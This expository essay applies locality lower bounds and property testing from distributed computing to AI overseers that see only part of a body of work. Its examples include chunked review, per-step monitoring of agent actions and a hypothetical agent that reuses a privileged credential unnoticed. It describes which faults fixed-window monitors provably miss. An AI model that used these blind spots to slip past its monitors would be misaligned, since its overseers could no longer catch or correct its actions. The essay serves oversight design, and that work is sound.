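# Locality Lower Bounds and Overseers with Bounded Context

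## What is an overseer with bounded context, and what does "local" mean?

An overseer with bounded context is a person or model that must judge a body of work while seeing only a limited part of it at a time. Editors, auditors and code reviewers work this way to some degree. This matters in AI safety because AI systems produce long proofs, large programs and long records of their own actions, and whoever checks these rarely takes in the whole at once. Distributed computing, the study of networks of cooperating processors, has theorems about a very similar situation, in which each processor sees only its own surroundings and the processors must together decide whether the whole network has a required property. The theorems separate the properties that such observers can check from those they cannot, no matter how capable each observer is.

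Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each resting on the one before, and step 1 rests only on step 1,000. The argument is circular and proves nothing. Reviewers read it in excerpts of 21 consecutive steps and approve an excerpt if every step in it follows from its predecessor. They would approve every excerpt, including the one that runs from step 991 to step 1,000 and then from step 1 to step 11, because each inference is sound.

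Each step in this argument follows from the one before it, so the fault is not in any single step. Deleting any one link would leave an ordinary chain with an unsupported start, and a reader of that excerpt would notice the gap. The example assumes that the steps have names, so that one can cite another, but that the names do not reveal a step's position in the whole. If the steps had trustworthy position numbers, a reader at the join would see step 1 resting on step 1,000 and object. But such numbers are extra information that somebody has to supply and somebody else has to trust. Without such help, the difficulty is general. *Survey of Distributed Decision* (Feuilloley and Fraigniaud, 2016) lists the absence of cycles among the properties that processors cannot decide from their own surroundings.

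### Why overseers see only a part

Human reviewers have limited time, and language models have a context window, which limits how much text they can take in at once. Reading also costs money, so an overseer may read less than it could. AI agents add to the problem by producing a large volume of logs. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the tool use and reasoning of the company's internal coding agents after their sessions end. People then review only the cases that the model flags as suspicious.

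Bounded overseers first came up in the alignment literature because some researchers wanted to narrow the overseer's view on purpose. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Paul Christiano worried about "attacks", messages that would make even a well-meaning overseer stop cooperating, and he proposed that a group break each large query into parts too simple to contain one. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random queries to contain no attack, but "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰. He accepted that the group would be less capable as a result. For example, it would have to translate a French sentence without any translator seeing the whole sentence, and the translation would be worse.

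That proposal is usually called low-bandwidth oversight. The non-profit Ought built a research programme around a related idea. In *Factored Cognition*, Ought asks whether people can solve hard problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from participants who do not know the big picture. In a May 2018 talk, Ought described isolated workspaces, in each of which one person works for perhaps 15 minutes. That person can ask others sub-questions and can pass along a pointer to a whole book without having read it. Whether this works is partly an empirical question, and Ought and others later ran experiments on it.

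Both proposals are mainly about producing answers. Checking finished work is a narrower task, and for that task the mathematics is much further along.

### From networks to oversight

To apply the theorems, one has to describe a body of work as a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Someone divides the work into pieces, such as paragraphs, functions or an agent's actions, and each piece becomes a node. An edge joins two pieces wherever a reviewer can follow a link from one to the other. The link may be a citation, a function call or simply that one piece comes next in the text.

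| In the network | In oversight | In the circular argument |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Piece of the work | One step |
| Edge | Link that a reviewer can follow | "Rests on" |
| Input of a node | Content of the piece | Wording of the step |
| View | Window | 21 consecutive steps |
| Rejection by a node | Alarm | A reader objects |
| Acceptance by all nodes | Approval of the whole | No reader objects |

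The standard setting for the theorems is the LOCAL model. *Local Distributed Decision* (Fraigniaud, Korman and Peleg, 2010) describes a network in which all processors start together and work in synchronous rounds without faults. At the start, each processor has only its own name and input. In each round it sends messages to its neighbours, receives theirs, and computes. Messages can be any size, so a processor can send everything it has. After one round it has its neighbours' inputs, and after t rounds it has everything within t links and nothing from further away.

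That region is the node's radius-t view. An algorithm that runs for t rounds therefore amounts to a function from radius-t views to outputs, so its running time is also the distance from which a node can receive information. Hirvonen and Suomela (2023) prove in *Distributed Algorithms 2020* that if two nodes have identical surroundings out to radius r, they are in the same state in every round up to r. Most impossibility results in this area depend on this theorem. The proof goes round by round. Nodes that start in the same state send the same messages, so their neighbours receive the same messages, and a difference more than r links away cannot affect either node within r rounds. In this theorem, the surroundings include the nodes' names.

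Definitions differ on how much computing power a node has, and Cruciani, Das and colleagues (2026) show in *Is a LOCAL algorithm computable?* that the difference can matter. They construct a labelling problem that nodes can solve in about log n rounds, where n is the number of nodes, if they may apply any function to their views. If they may apply only functions that a computer could evaluate, they need on the order of √n rounds. The gap closes if the nodes know any upper bound on n, however loose. A reviewer nearly always has such a bound for the document in hand, so the difference is unlikely to matter much for oversight. The definition that allows any function is more useful for proving limits. If nodes that can compute anything still fail at a task, the obstacle is distance, and a more intelligent reviewer with the same window would face it too.

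Local decision adds a rule for combining verdicts. Every node inspects its view and accepts or rejects, and the network as a whole passes only if all nodes accept. In the notation of *Polynomial Time Local Decision Revisited* (2026), let L be the set of good instances, G a graph and x the inputs of its nodes. An algorithm A with locality radius t decides L if, for every instance and every way of naming the nodes,

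(G, x) ∈ L ⇔ A accepts the radius-t view of every node of G.

In a correct local check, every node accepts a good instance and at least one node rejects a bad one. The standard example of a property that can be checked this way is a colouring in which neighbours must have different colours. Each node compares its colour with those of its neighbours, so any clash is visible to the two nodes involved. A standard example of a property that can't be checked locally is having at most one leader in a network, since two leaders may be far apart, each in a neighbourhood that looks normal.

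The rule is lopsided. As Feuilloley and Fraigniaud point out, nodes can confirm locally that a colouring is proper, but they may need to communicate over long distances to confirm that it is improper, because a node far from the clash has no local evidence of it. A majority vote would run into the same problem on most classical tasks. It would also run into it with a panel of reviewers who each read a different excerpt, since if only two of a thousand see the faulty passage, the others would wrongly outvote them.

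Applying these results to oversight is an interpretation, not a theorem. It assumes that the verdict on each window depends only on that window's content. This assumption fails if reviewers compare notes, or if a single reader carries a summary from chapter to chapter. In network terms, notes are messages, and enough rounds of messages can carry information from anywhere in the network. Ought's workspaces pass questions down and answers back up, so the limits on isolated windows do not automatically apply to factored cognition as a whole.

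The rule also assumes that reviewers never raise false alarms. If 1,000 reviewers each independently raise a false alarm 1% of the time, a flawless argument passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about four times in 100,000. Real schemes therefore soften the rule, typically by sending an alarm to a second reader instead of rejecting the work outright. The theorems describe what reviewers with small windows could achieve if they made no errors.

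### Radius is not window size

The LOCAL model measures only how far a node must see in the graph, but an overseer is limited by how much text it must read. *Seeing Far vs. Seeing Wide* (Rosenbaum and Suomela, 2019) calls the first quantity distance and the second volume, which in a graph is the number of nodes a node must see.

On a chain, limiting the window size is nearly the same as limiting the radius. A window of w pieces centered on a step reaches about w/2 links each way, so 21 steps give a radius of 10. If each piece instead links to three others and the links do not loop back, a radius-1 view holds 4 pieces, a radius-2 view 10 and a radius-3 view 22, so a window of 21 pieces fully covers a radius of only 2. With this kind of branching, each extra link of radius roughly doubles the number of pieces to read, so the radius a window can fully cover grows like the logarithm of w. In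 a program where 200 functions call one utility function, even the radius-1 view of that utility is too large for the 21-piece window.

Radius can also understate how much an overseer must read. On the chain of 1,000 steps, a radius of 10 covers about 2% of the argument. In the branching graph, a radius-9 view has room for 1,534 pieces, so a reviewer at the centre of a well-balanced work of 1,000 pieces would see all of it. If a theorem shows that some property needs a radius of log n, an overseer may therefore have to read everything. Rosenbaum and Suomela give a problem on tree-like graphs where each node needs information from only about log n links away, but the number of nodes it needs information from grows in proportion to n. In their problems, each node produces its part of a solution rather than judging a finished one, but the pieces are counted the same way for both tasks.

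In the volume model, a node can also choose where to look next as it goes, provided that the region it has seen stays connected. A reviewer with that freedom can use a window of 21 pieces to follow a single path 20 links away, leaving everything to the side unread. A connected window of w pieces that includes the starting piece always lies inside the radius-(w − 1) view of that piece. So if no algorithm of radius w − 1 can detect a property, isolated reviewers with connected windows of w pieces can't detect it either. The converse fails, because a property detectable within a small radius may need a very large window.

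### Windows that stay put and windows that jump

So far, each window has covered one piece and its surroundings. Many overseers have more freedom. An auditor can open a ledger at any page, and a model with a search tool can open any file. *Non-Local Probes Do Not Help with Graph Problems* (Göös, Hirvonen and colleagues, 2015) compares these two kinds of access.

They begin with a case in which jumping helps greatly. Every node holds a 0 or a 1, and all nodes must output the same value, which at least one of them must hold. If nodes can probe anywhere in the network, each copies the value of node number 1, which takes one probe. If they can only communicate with neighbours, the time they need grows in proportion to the size of the network. The jump is so useful because the shared name "node number 1" directs every node to the same place. For the circular argument, the counterpart would be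 a reliable index entry for "the opening premise". A reviewer who could go straight there would find out whether the argument has one. Without an index, even a reader who lands on the point where the circle closes sees one step resting on another, as everywhere else in the argument.

Göös and colleagues prove that jumping to distant nodes does not help with a large class of labelling problems. These are problems on graphs where each node has at most a fixed number of neighbours, where names carry no meaning and each connected part of the graph has a valid solution of its own. In the proof, each node treats the network as a small part of a vastly larger one. The rest is fictitious, its structure is known to every node, and all the names are randomly shuffled. A probe to a distant name then almost certainly lands in the fictitious part, where the node can work out the answer itself, so it does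 not need real distant probes.

The theorem covers deterministic algorithms that keep no memory between queries, and it requires the number of probes to grow more slowly than the square root of log n, which is very few. It also applies to producing labellings. When the task is to judge finished work, an overseer who samples at random can do much better than one who examines a single neighbourhood, at least when there are many faults.

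### Three schemes of oversight

Three ways of overseeing AI systems differ mainly in where the window lies and who places it.

In chunked review, someone cuts a long document or a codebase into windows, a person or a model reads each one separately, and the overseer combines the verdicts. If the readers share nothing and a single alarm is enough to stop the work, this is almost the same as local decision, except that there may be fewer windows than pieces.

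In per-step monitoring, a monitor judges an agent's actions one at a time, seeing little or none of the history. The actions form a chain in time, and the monitor must judge each one before the later ones exist.

In debate over excerpts, two AI systems argue before a judge about whether the work has some property, and the judge reads only the few passages they point to. These passages can come from anywhere in the work, but each system chooses them to help it win.

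## What can a view of fixed radius never decide?

The reviewers of the 1,000-step circular argument approve every excerpt, and reading more carefully would not change that. One reviewer sees the 21 steps centred on step 500. If step 1 were rewritten to state an accepted fact instead of relying on step 1,000, the circle would become a sound chain of 1,000 steps, but this reviewer's excerpt would not change. A reviewer who approves every excerpt of every sound chain must therefore approve this excerpt in the circle too.

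The same construction works for every other excerpt, with the cut in a different place. For the excerpt that contains the join, we can cut the link between steps 500 and 501 and let step 501 state the accepted fact. Each reviewer sees only one excerpt, and each excerpt occurs in some sound chain, so no reviewer objects and the circle passes, even though no single sound chain contains all of its excerpts.

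The general indistinguishability argument is that if every view in a bad instance also occurs in some good instance, reviewers who accept all good instances also accept the bad one.

The alteration changes two neighbouring steps, the one that loses its successor and the one that gains a new ground. It is invisible when both lie outside the window. A 21-step window therefore fails on every circle of 23 steps or more, and a radius of r fails on every circle of 2r + 3 steps or more. To catch a circle of 1,000 steps, some reviewer would need a radius of at least 499, which takes in 999 of the steps. The required radius grows in proportion to the length n, so no radius that grows more slowly than n, written o(n), is enough.

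### Why a more capable reviewer does no better

Greater intelligence does not help a reviewer, because nothing in the proof depends on how the reviewer reaches a verdict. Extra computing time tied to the size of the whole graph does not help either. *Polynomial Time Local Decision Revisited* compares nodes that may compute for a time polynomial in the size of their own view with nodes that may compute for a time polynomial in the size of the entire graph, which can be far longer. Both kinds can decide exactly the same properties. Roughly, this is because a node cannot see how large the graph is, so it cannot safely use the larger allowance. Nodes with no time limit can decide more properties, but only through deeper analysis of what is already in view.

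Many other lower bounds depend on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard to compute. A prominent one was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of short logical clauses can all be true together, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm, with a formal proof in Lean. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis now rests on a false premise, although OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

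The locality bounds remain just as strong, because they don't depend on any problem being hard to compute. The model already lets each node solve 3-SAT, or any other problem, without counting the time this takes.

Applying the result to a written argument requires assuming that the reviewers cannot settle its claims independently. The network version needs no such assumption, because the nodes of a circle carry only names. The steps of an argument make claims, so a reviewer who knows that step 500 is false can reject a circular argument that would otherwise pass, since no sound chain from true premises contains a false step. A more knowledgeable reviewer can settle more claims, so ability does help in that sense. But people mostly ask for an argument when they can't settle the claim without one, and then the reviewer has only the structure to go on.

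### Sorting properties by radius

In their 2010 paper, Fraigniaud and colleagues define LD(t), for "local decision", as the class of properties that nodes can decide in t rounds. Every property that a computer can decide belongs to LD(n), because after n rounds each node has seen the whole network. The important question is which properties belong to LD(t) when t is small.

Proper colouring is in LD(1). So is the property that the marked nodes form a maximal independent set, meaning that no two are neighbours and no other node could be added without breaking this rule. Each marked node checks that it has no marked neighbour, and each unmarked node checks that it has at least one.

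A definition doesn't always make it obvious whether a property is local. Cographs, for example, are defined as the graphs built from single nodes by repeatedly placing graphs side by side and swapping links for non-links. They are also exactly the graphs in which no four nodes induce a path, and a node can look for such a path within a small radius. Fraigniaud and colleagues attribute this theorem to Seinsche and note that it is not easy to prove. In oversight, a requirement that appears to need a full reading may likewise have an equivalent form that reviewers can check in small windows, though somebody would have to find it.

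The table illustrates several properties with rough counterparts in reviewed work, assuming that reviewers can follow only the links described.

| Property | Radius needed | Counterpart in reviewed work |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours have different colours | 1 | Each call passes the type of value that the function expects |
| There are no cycles | Proportional to n | No step of an argument ends up supporting itself |
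| Chosen links form a spanning tree | Proportional to n | Every task in a plan traces back to one original request |
| At most one node is a leader | Proportional to n | Only one module writes to the payment record |
| All nodes hold a value that some node proposed | Proportional to n | The figure that every chapter repeats has a source in one of them |

A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the nodes without forming a cycle. Suppose the network is a ring and every node chooses the link to its clockwise neighbour. The chosen links form a cycle, but as with the circular argument, no view of fixed radius can reveal it, because each view would look the same in a valid instance where one node outside the view chooses differently.

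The proof for leaders needs two good instances: a long path with a leader only at the left end, and the same path with a leader only at the right end. If both ends have leaders, nodes in the left half see exactly what they would see in the first instance, and nodes in the right half see what they would see in the second. Every node accepts in the good instances, so every node also accepts the path with two leaders.

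Local checks can verify only part of the last row. Neighbours can confirm that they hold the same value, and in a connected network this establishes that everyone does. But they can't confirm that anybody proposed it, because the proposer may be far away or may not exist. Similarly, chapters that all repeat one figure would pass this kind of check whether or not the figure had a source.

Deciding whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing links, also needs a radius proportional to n. A graph of five hubs, with a long path joining every pair, is not planar. But the view from a node near a hub shows only four arms leading away, and the view from any other node shows only a line. These views also occur in trees, which are planar.

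### What chance can add

So far, every reviewer has given a fixed verdict on each view. Letting reviewers toss coins changes the answer for leaders. Fraigniaud and colleagues describe a rule that needs no communication. A leader says yes with probability p and no otherwise, and every other node says yes.

With one leader, the network passes with probability p. With two leaders, both must say yes, which happens with probability p², so the network fails with probability q = 1 − p². This gives

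p² + q = 1.

If the rule is right equally often on good and bad networks, then p = q and p² + p = 1, so p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. If it passes good networks 90% of the time, it catches a second leader only 19% of the time. These odds are poor, but a rule with fixed verdicts at any small radius cannot guarantee catching the second leader even once.

The 2010 paper proves that, for hereditary properties, no randomized algorithm with a radius of o(n) can beat this curve. A property is hereditary if, whenever an instance has it, every connected part of that instance has it too. Proper colouring, planarity, acyclicity and having at most one leader are all hereditary.

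Suppose that coin-tossing nodes with radius t could achieve p² + q > 1. Consider a network with a wide buffer across the middle, where the left side plus the buffer is good on its own, and so is the right side plus the buffer. The buffer must contain a strip where the nodes almost certainly all accept. Otherwise it would contain many well-separated strips, each with an independent chance of a node rejecting, and the good left part would pass with probability less than p. The nodes to the left of that strip see only what they would see in the good left part, so they all accept with probability at least p. The same holds on the right. The two sides are too far apart to influence each other, so both accept with probability at least p². Requiring the strip to accept as well lowers this bound by only a small amount δ, so the whole network passes with probability at least p² − δ. If δ is small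 enough, this is more than 1 − q, the highest probability with which a bad network may pass, so the whole network must be good.

Above the threshold, two good parts with a wide enough overlap always make a good whole. The property of having at most one leader fails this test, because two parts can each have one leader outside the overlap, which makes each part good but gives the whole two leaders. If a hereditary property passes the test, nodes can decide it without randomness. Each node checks whether its surroundings, out to a fixed multiple of t, would be a good instance by themselves.

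The threshold does not hold for all properties. Fraigniaud, Korman and colleagues conjectured in *Randomized Distributed Decision* (2012) that it does, and proved it for paths with a constant radius and finitely many possible inputs. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud report a later proof that, for every c ≥ 2, coin-tossing nodes can decide some property in one round with p^c + q > 1, although nodes without coins need a radius of order at least √n. Those properties are not hereditary, so the result for leaders still holds.

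In ordinary computing, running a weakly reliable random test many times and taking the majority verdict can make it reliable. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud explain that this fails here because a different node may reject a bad network in each run. Each node may then reject only once and accept in every other run, so taking the majority at each node would wrongly accept the network.

A higher limit on the number of marked nodes makes a single extra mark harder to detect. For a limit of k, Fraigniaud and colleagues (2012) have each marked node output yes with probability p^(1/k). A network with k marks then passes with probability p, and one with k + 1 marks fails with probability 1 − p^(1+1/k). They prove that no algorithm of radius o(n) can beat this trade-off. With a limit of ten and p = 0.9, an eleventh mark raises an alarm about 11% of the time. Larger violations are easier to detect. With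 100 marks, the same rule raises an alarm about 65% of the time, and random sampling relies on a similar effect.

For example, suppose an AI agent is allowed to use a privileged credential once, and each monitor sees one use with no record of any others. The balanced rule would raise a false alarm on 38% of permitted single uses and miss 38% of double uses. A shared counter would eliminate both errors, so the bound applies only when the monitors don't have one.

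Randomness barely helps with the circular argument. The 2012 paper proves that if nodes with radius o(n) accept trees with probability p and reject networks with cycles with probability q, then p + q cannot exceed 1 by any fixed amount. The proof compares a ring with two paths that have the same n nodes and the same names but cut the ring at different places. The first path shows that some stretch of the ring almost never contains a rejecting node. The second path, cut in the middle of that stretch, shows that with probability at least p, no node in the rest of the ring rejects.

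The same steps limit how often reviewers can catch the circle in the 1,000-step argument. A sound chain of that length has room for 23 stretches of 22 steps, far enough apart for reviewers with radius 10 to judge them independently. If a sound chain passes 90% of the time, at least one of those stretches must have a chance of at least 0.9^(1/23), or about 99.5%, of raising no alarms. The reviewers therefore catch the circle at most about 10.5% of the time. Someone who rejected one argument in ten at random would catch it 10% of the time.

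These bounds also assume that each reviewer answers only yes or no, and that a single no is enough to reject. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud describe a variant in which nodes return longer answers and a central party interprets them together. If each node has at most a fixed number of neighbours, answers of a fixed length are enough to detect cycles. This is plausible because a connected network is a tree exactly when it has one link fewer than it has nodes, and the central party can add up the links. In the circular argument, each reviewer could report whether the step at the centre of its excerpt is a starting premise. If all 1,000 report that it is not, the coordinator knows that the argument has no starting premise.

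### Checking a solution and producing one

Many famous results on locality concern a different task, in which the nodes must produce a solution together. The classic example is Linial's lower bound for colouring a ring of n nodes with three colours. The lecture chapter *Locality Lower Bounds* proves that every deterministic algorithm for this task needs at least (log* n)/2 − 1 rounds, where log* n is essentially the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 2 or below.

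The proof treats each possible view as a point and joins two points if those views could belong to neighbours. A colouring algorithm must give joined views different colours. If a node sees only its own name, any two names could be neighbours, so the algorithm needs n colours. Each further name in the view can reduce the number of colours needed to no less than its logarithm, and a radius of r adds 2r names. Repeated logarithms shrink n very fast, so the lower bound on rounds grows extremely slowly. For a ring with 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ nodes, where n has almost 20,000 digits, the bound is two rounds.

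Kuhn, Moscibroda and Wattenhofer (2004), in *What Cannot Be Computed Locally!*, prove larger bounds for other tasks, such as finding a small vertex cover, a set of nodes that touches every link. They build a network in which a large group of nodes borders a much smaller group. Choosing the small group would cover all the links between them. But neighbours from the two groups see the same pattern of links out to distance k, so within k rounds they have no good basis for deciding which of them should join. Any k-round algorithm therefore includes much of the large group. To come within a constant factor of the smallest cover, nodes need at least on the order of √(log n / log log n) rounds. The same bound applies to producing a maximal independent set, although nodes can check one in a single round.

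Naor and Stockmeyer studied labelling problems in which a finite list of allowed neighbourhoods defines a valid solution. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud recount two of Naor and Stockmeyer's results. No general procedure can tell whether such a problem has a constant-round algorithm, and if a randomised algorithm can produce a solution in a constant number of rounds, a deterministic one can too. Randomness helps more with deciding whether an instance is valid, because a single alarm is enough to reject a bad instance, as in the example of the leaders.

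These bounds on producing a solution don't limit a reviewer of finished work. The difference between producing and checking can even help an overseer. For example, an AI system that sees the entire network can produce a maximal independent set, and reviewers who each see one node and its neighbours can check it completely. The production bounds matter for schemes such as factored cognition, but only if the participants exchange too few rounds of messages to learn about distant parts of the problem.

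Checking a solution can take longer than building one. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud describe a model in which neighbours can exchange only about log n bits per round, where n is the number of nodes. In this model, nodes can build a spanning tree in a number of rounds proportional to D, the greatest distance between any two nodes, but checking whether a given set of links is a spanning tree can take on the order of √n + D rounds. If reviewers can pass each other only short notes, redoing a piece of work may likewise be faster than checking the version they received.

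### What reviewers know from outside the window

A reviewer usually knows something about the whole, such as its length. In the labelling problem of Cruciani and colleagues, any upper bound on n closes the gap between √n and log n rounds. The network is a grid whose rows record the successive states of a running computer program. All rows must output the same bit, and if the program finishes within the grid, the bit must match its final answer. A tree attached to each row lets the row read its own state in about log n rounds. The row could then simulate the rest of the run, but the simulation would never end if the program doesn't finish. An upper bound on n limits how many more steps could fit in the grid. If the program hasn't finished within that many steps, the row can safely output 0.

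Knowing the number of nodes can matter for decision tasks as well as production tasks. *Polynomial Time Local Decision Revisited* uses the property that every label on a path is larger than the number of nodes. If the nodes know this number, each can compare it with its own label without looking at its neighbours. If they don't, a path of 150 nodes all labelled 100 looks, from any small window, like part of a path of 50 nodes with the same labels, even though only the shorter path has the property.

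In that example, the good instance that hides the bad one is shorter, so knowing the length rules it out. In the circular argument, the circle and the sound chain both have 1,000 steps, so telling every reviewer the exact length rules out neither. The same is true of the two leaders on a path and the spanning tree on a ring, so all three limits still hold for reviewers who know the document's length. Outside information would expose the circle only if it differed between the circle and every chain that resembles it. A trustworthy count of the starting premises would do that, as would labels giving each step's distance from a premise, which neighbours could check against each other.

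## How much can random spot checks find?

The reviewers considered so far each judge one fixed neighbourhood. An auditor who can open any part of the work, but only a few parts, faces a different limit. Suppose a coding agent has changed 10,000 files, 1% of them are bad, and the auditor will recognise any bad file they open. If the auditor opens 300 files at random, the chance that all of them are good is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the audit finds a bad file about 95% of the time. If only one file is bad, the chance of finding it is 300 in 10,000, or 3%. The auditor would need to open 9,500 files to raise that chance to 95%.

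When faults are common, the total number of files hardly matters. If 1% of a million files are bad, 300 random checks will find a bad one about 95% of the time. In general, about 3/ε checks give the same chance of finding a fault that affects a fraction ε of the pieces. This holds even if someone chose where to put the faults, as long as they couldn't predict which files the auditor would open.

A clean sample of 300 therefore supports the claim that fewer than 1% of the files are bad. A set of 10,000 could still contain dozens of bad files.

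### What a tester guarantees

Property testing extends this kind of sampling to properties of a whole object. An object is ε-far from having a property if more than a fraction ε of it would have to change to give it the property. Bogdanov, Obata and Trevisan, in *A Lower Bound for Testing 3-Colorability in Bounded-degree Graphs*, use the standard definition of a tester. It must, with probability at least 2/3, accept any object that has the property and reject any object that is ε-far from having it. It may give either answer on anything in between. Running the tester enough times and taking the majority verdict makes errors as rare as desired. This works because each run gives a verdict on the whole object, which was not the case for the separate nodes of a network.

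The single bad file and the circular argument of 1,000 steps both fall in between. The argument is one step, or 0.1%, away from a sound one, so a tester with ε = 1% may accept it.

The usual setting for graphs with few links per node is the bounded-degree query model, in which each node has at most a fixed number d of neighbours. A query names a node and a number i, and the answer is the node's i-th neighbour. The tester can start at any node and has unlimited memory and computing time, so only the number of queries counts. A graph with n nodes is ε-far from a property if more than εdn links would have to change to give it that property. In an audit, a query would mean opening a piece and following one of its links. As before, this assumes that the links capture the dependencies that matter between the pieces.

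A tester with one-sided error always accepts a graph that has the property, so it can reject only when it finds something no such graph could contain. A tester with two-sided error may also reject on statistical grounds. For example, Czumaj, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity*, note that testing whether an undirected graph has no cycles takes on the order of √n queries with one-sided error, but with two-sided error the number depends only on ε.

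The test that needs fewer checks relies on counting links and connected parts. In a graph without cycles, the number of links equals the number of nodes minus the number of connected parts. Any surplus link closes a cycle, so a graph that is far from cycle-free has many surplus links. The tester can estimate the number of links by counting the neighbours of random nodes. It can estimate the number of connected parts by checking how many of those nodes belong to small parts, since there cannot be many large ones. If it estimates that there are many surplus links, it can reject the graph without finding a cycle.

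Counting starting premises also exposed the circular argument when every reviewer reported whether a step was one. A sample of those reports would not be enough, because a sound chain has only one starting premise in 1,000 steps, and a sample of 21 would miss it about 98% of the time.

### Faults that appear only in combination

A software system might convert data between two formats every time one module passes it to another. Each module can then keep to a single format only if linked modules use different formats. This is possible exactly when the graph of modules and links is bipartite, meaning it has no cycle of odd length. No module is faulty by itself, and neither is any group of modules whose links form no cycle.

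*Near-optimal quantum query lower bounds on bipartiteness and expansion testing* (Kayal, Sen and Szabó, 2026) uses a variant that makes the difficulty easy to see. Each link has a label, "same" or "different", that describes the formats at its two ends. In the good instances, the labels follow from a hidden choice of format for every module. In the bad ones, a coin toss decides each label. A tester cannot tell the two cases apart until the links it has seen form a cycle. Before then, the labels look like coin tosses in both cases, because some choice of formats fits any labels on a tree. Replacing each "same" link with a path of two links and each "different" link with a path of three turns this variant into ordinary bipartiteness.

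Short cycles are rare in a large random graph, so the tester can close a cycle only by chance. After Q queries, it has seen roughly Q nodes, and the next link leads to one of them with probability about Q/n. Over the whole search, these chances add up to about Q²/n, which stays small until Q approaches √n. The same effect explains why 23 people, who form 253 pairs, are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. Among a million nodes, the chance of a repeat is 0.5% with 100 random picks, 39% with 1,000 and 86% with 2,000.

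Goldreich and Ron, in *A Sublinear Bipartite Tester for Bounded-Degree Graphs*, give a tester that nearly matches this limit. It needs √n queries times a factor polynomial in log n and 1/ε. It takes many random walks from each of a few random starting nodes, and rejects if two walks from the same start reach the same node, one after an even number of steps and the other after an odd number. Those two walks together contain an odd cycle, so the tester never rejects a bipartite graph. Ambainis, Childs and Liu (2010), in *Quantum Property Testing for Bounded-Degree Graphs*, give a quantum algorithm that searches for such coincidences faster, in about n^(1/3) steps. Kayal and colleagues prove that no quantum tester can do substantially better.

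Testing becomes much harder with three formats instead of two. A graph is 3-colourable if each node can be given one of three colours so that neighbours differ. The nodes could be tasks that must fit into three time slots, with a link between any two that conflict. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that any tester for this property needs a number of queries proportional to n.

Their proof starts with systems of equations modulo 2. The equations x + y = 0, y + z = 0 and x + z = 1 can't all hold, because the left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 1. Any two of them can hold, so a tester must read all three to notice the contradiction. The systems in the proof have three variables in each equation and many more equations than variables. Their left sides have no such dependency among any δn equations, where δ is a small constant. A good system gets its right sides from a secret solution. A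 bad one gets them at random, and then almost certainly no assignment satisfies much more than half of the equations. To a tester that reads fewer than δn equations, the right sides look like independent coin tosses in both cases. The proof then translates the equations into a graph so that a tester could answer each query about the graph by looking up a fixed number of equations.

The paper doesn't calculate the constant. If it were 1%, a tester would need at least 10,000 queries for a graph with a million nodes and at least a million queries for one with 100 million.

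The same paper has a starker result for one-sided error. Colouring nodes at random violates only a third of the links on average, so no graph is more than 1/3-far from 3-colourable. Yet some graphs are almost that far, even though every portion of up to δn links is 3-colourable. A tester could read a fixed share of such a graph and find a valid colouring for everything it had read. The obstacle is how much the tester reads, not computation, since a polynomial-time algorithm by Frieze and Jerrum that reads the whole graph can tell 3-colourable graphs from those that are 1/5-far. *Unbounded-width CSPs are Untestable in a Sublinear Number of Queries* (Fei, 2025) extends the linear bound to a large class of constraint problems, including all those known to be NP-hard.

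These bounds are about whether a valid colouring exists. If the author of a schedule also lists the slot for each task, random checks of linked pairs will find clashes as easily as they find bad files. An author can even encode an entire proof so that a few random checks are enough.

### Following links in one direction

A reader of an argument can usually see what a step rests on, but not which later steps rest on it. Czumaj and colleagues study the same restriction in directed graphs. Their tester can follow links only forwards, and must tell graphs with no directed cycles from graphs that are far from cycle-free, meaning that no small set of deletions would remove every cycle. This is the closest match to circular reasoning, although the circularity would have to be just as widespread.

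For every η between 0 and 1, there is provably some ε for which a tester needs at least on the order of n^(1−η) queries on a graph with n nodes, even with two-sided error. For η = 0.1 and a million nodes, that is about 250,000 queries, ignoring constant factors. Nobody yet knows whether, for a fixed ε, some tester could succeed by querying a share of the graph that shrinks toward zero as n grows.

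In their construction, all the cycles lie in a hidden core that has no short ones. Around it are several layers of cycle-free regions, each of which resembles the layers below it. A tester that starts in the core keeps wandering into these regions, and no link leads back. They also rule out a natural strategy that other researchers had proposed, in which the tester picks a few random starting points and explores outwards from each, level by level. On some graphs this takes a number of queries proportional to n.

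Following links backwards can greatly reduce the number of queries a tester needs. Czumaj and colleagues recount results by Bender and Ron on testing whether every node can reach every other. A tester that can follow links in both directions needs on the order of 1/ε queries, while one that can follow only outgoing links needs at least on the order of √n. This suggests that a reliable list of what cites each claim, or what calls each function, may help an auditor more than extra reading time.

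### Structure that makes testing cheap

For some properties, the number of queries does not grow with n. *Every Minor-Closed Property of Sparse Graphs is Testable* (Benjamini, Schramm and Shapira, 2008) proves this for every property that still holds after deleting nodes, deleting links or merging linked nodes. Planarity is the best-known example. Nodes that each judge only their own view need a radius proportional to n to decide planarity, but a tester only has to reject graphs that are far from planar, and it can combine what it sees across queries.

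In a network where every node has three links and no cycle is shorter than 20 links, every radius-9 view is a tree. Trees are planar, so no view contains a fault. But Euler's formula implies that a planar graph with no cycle shorter than 20 links has fewer than 2.23 links per node on average, so making this network planar would require removing at least a quarter of its links. A tester that samples some views and finds three links at every node has good grounds to reject the network, though it could not identify a faulty part.

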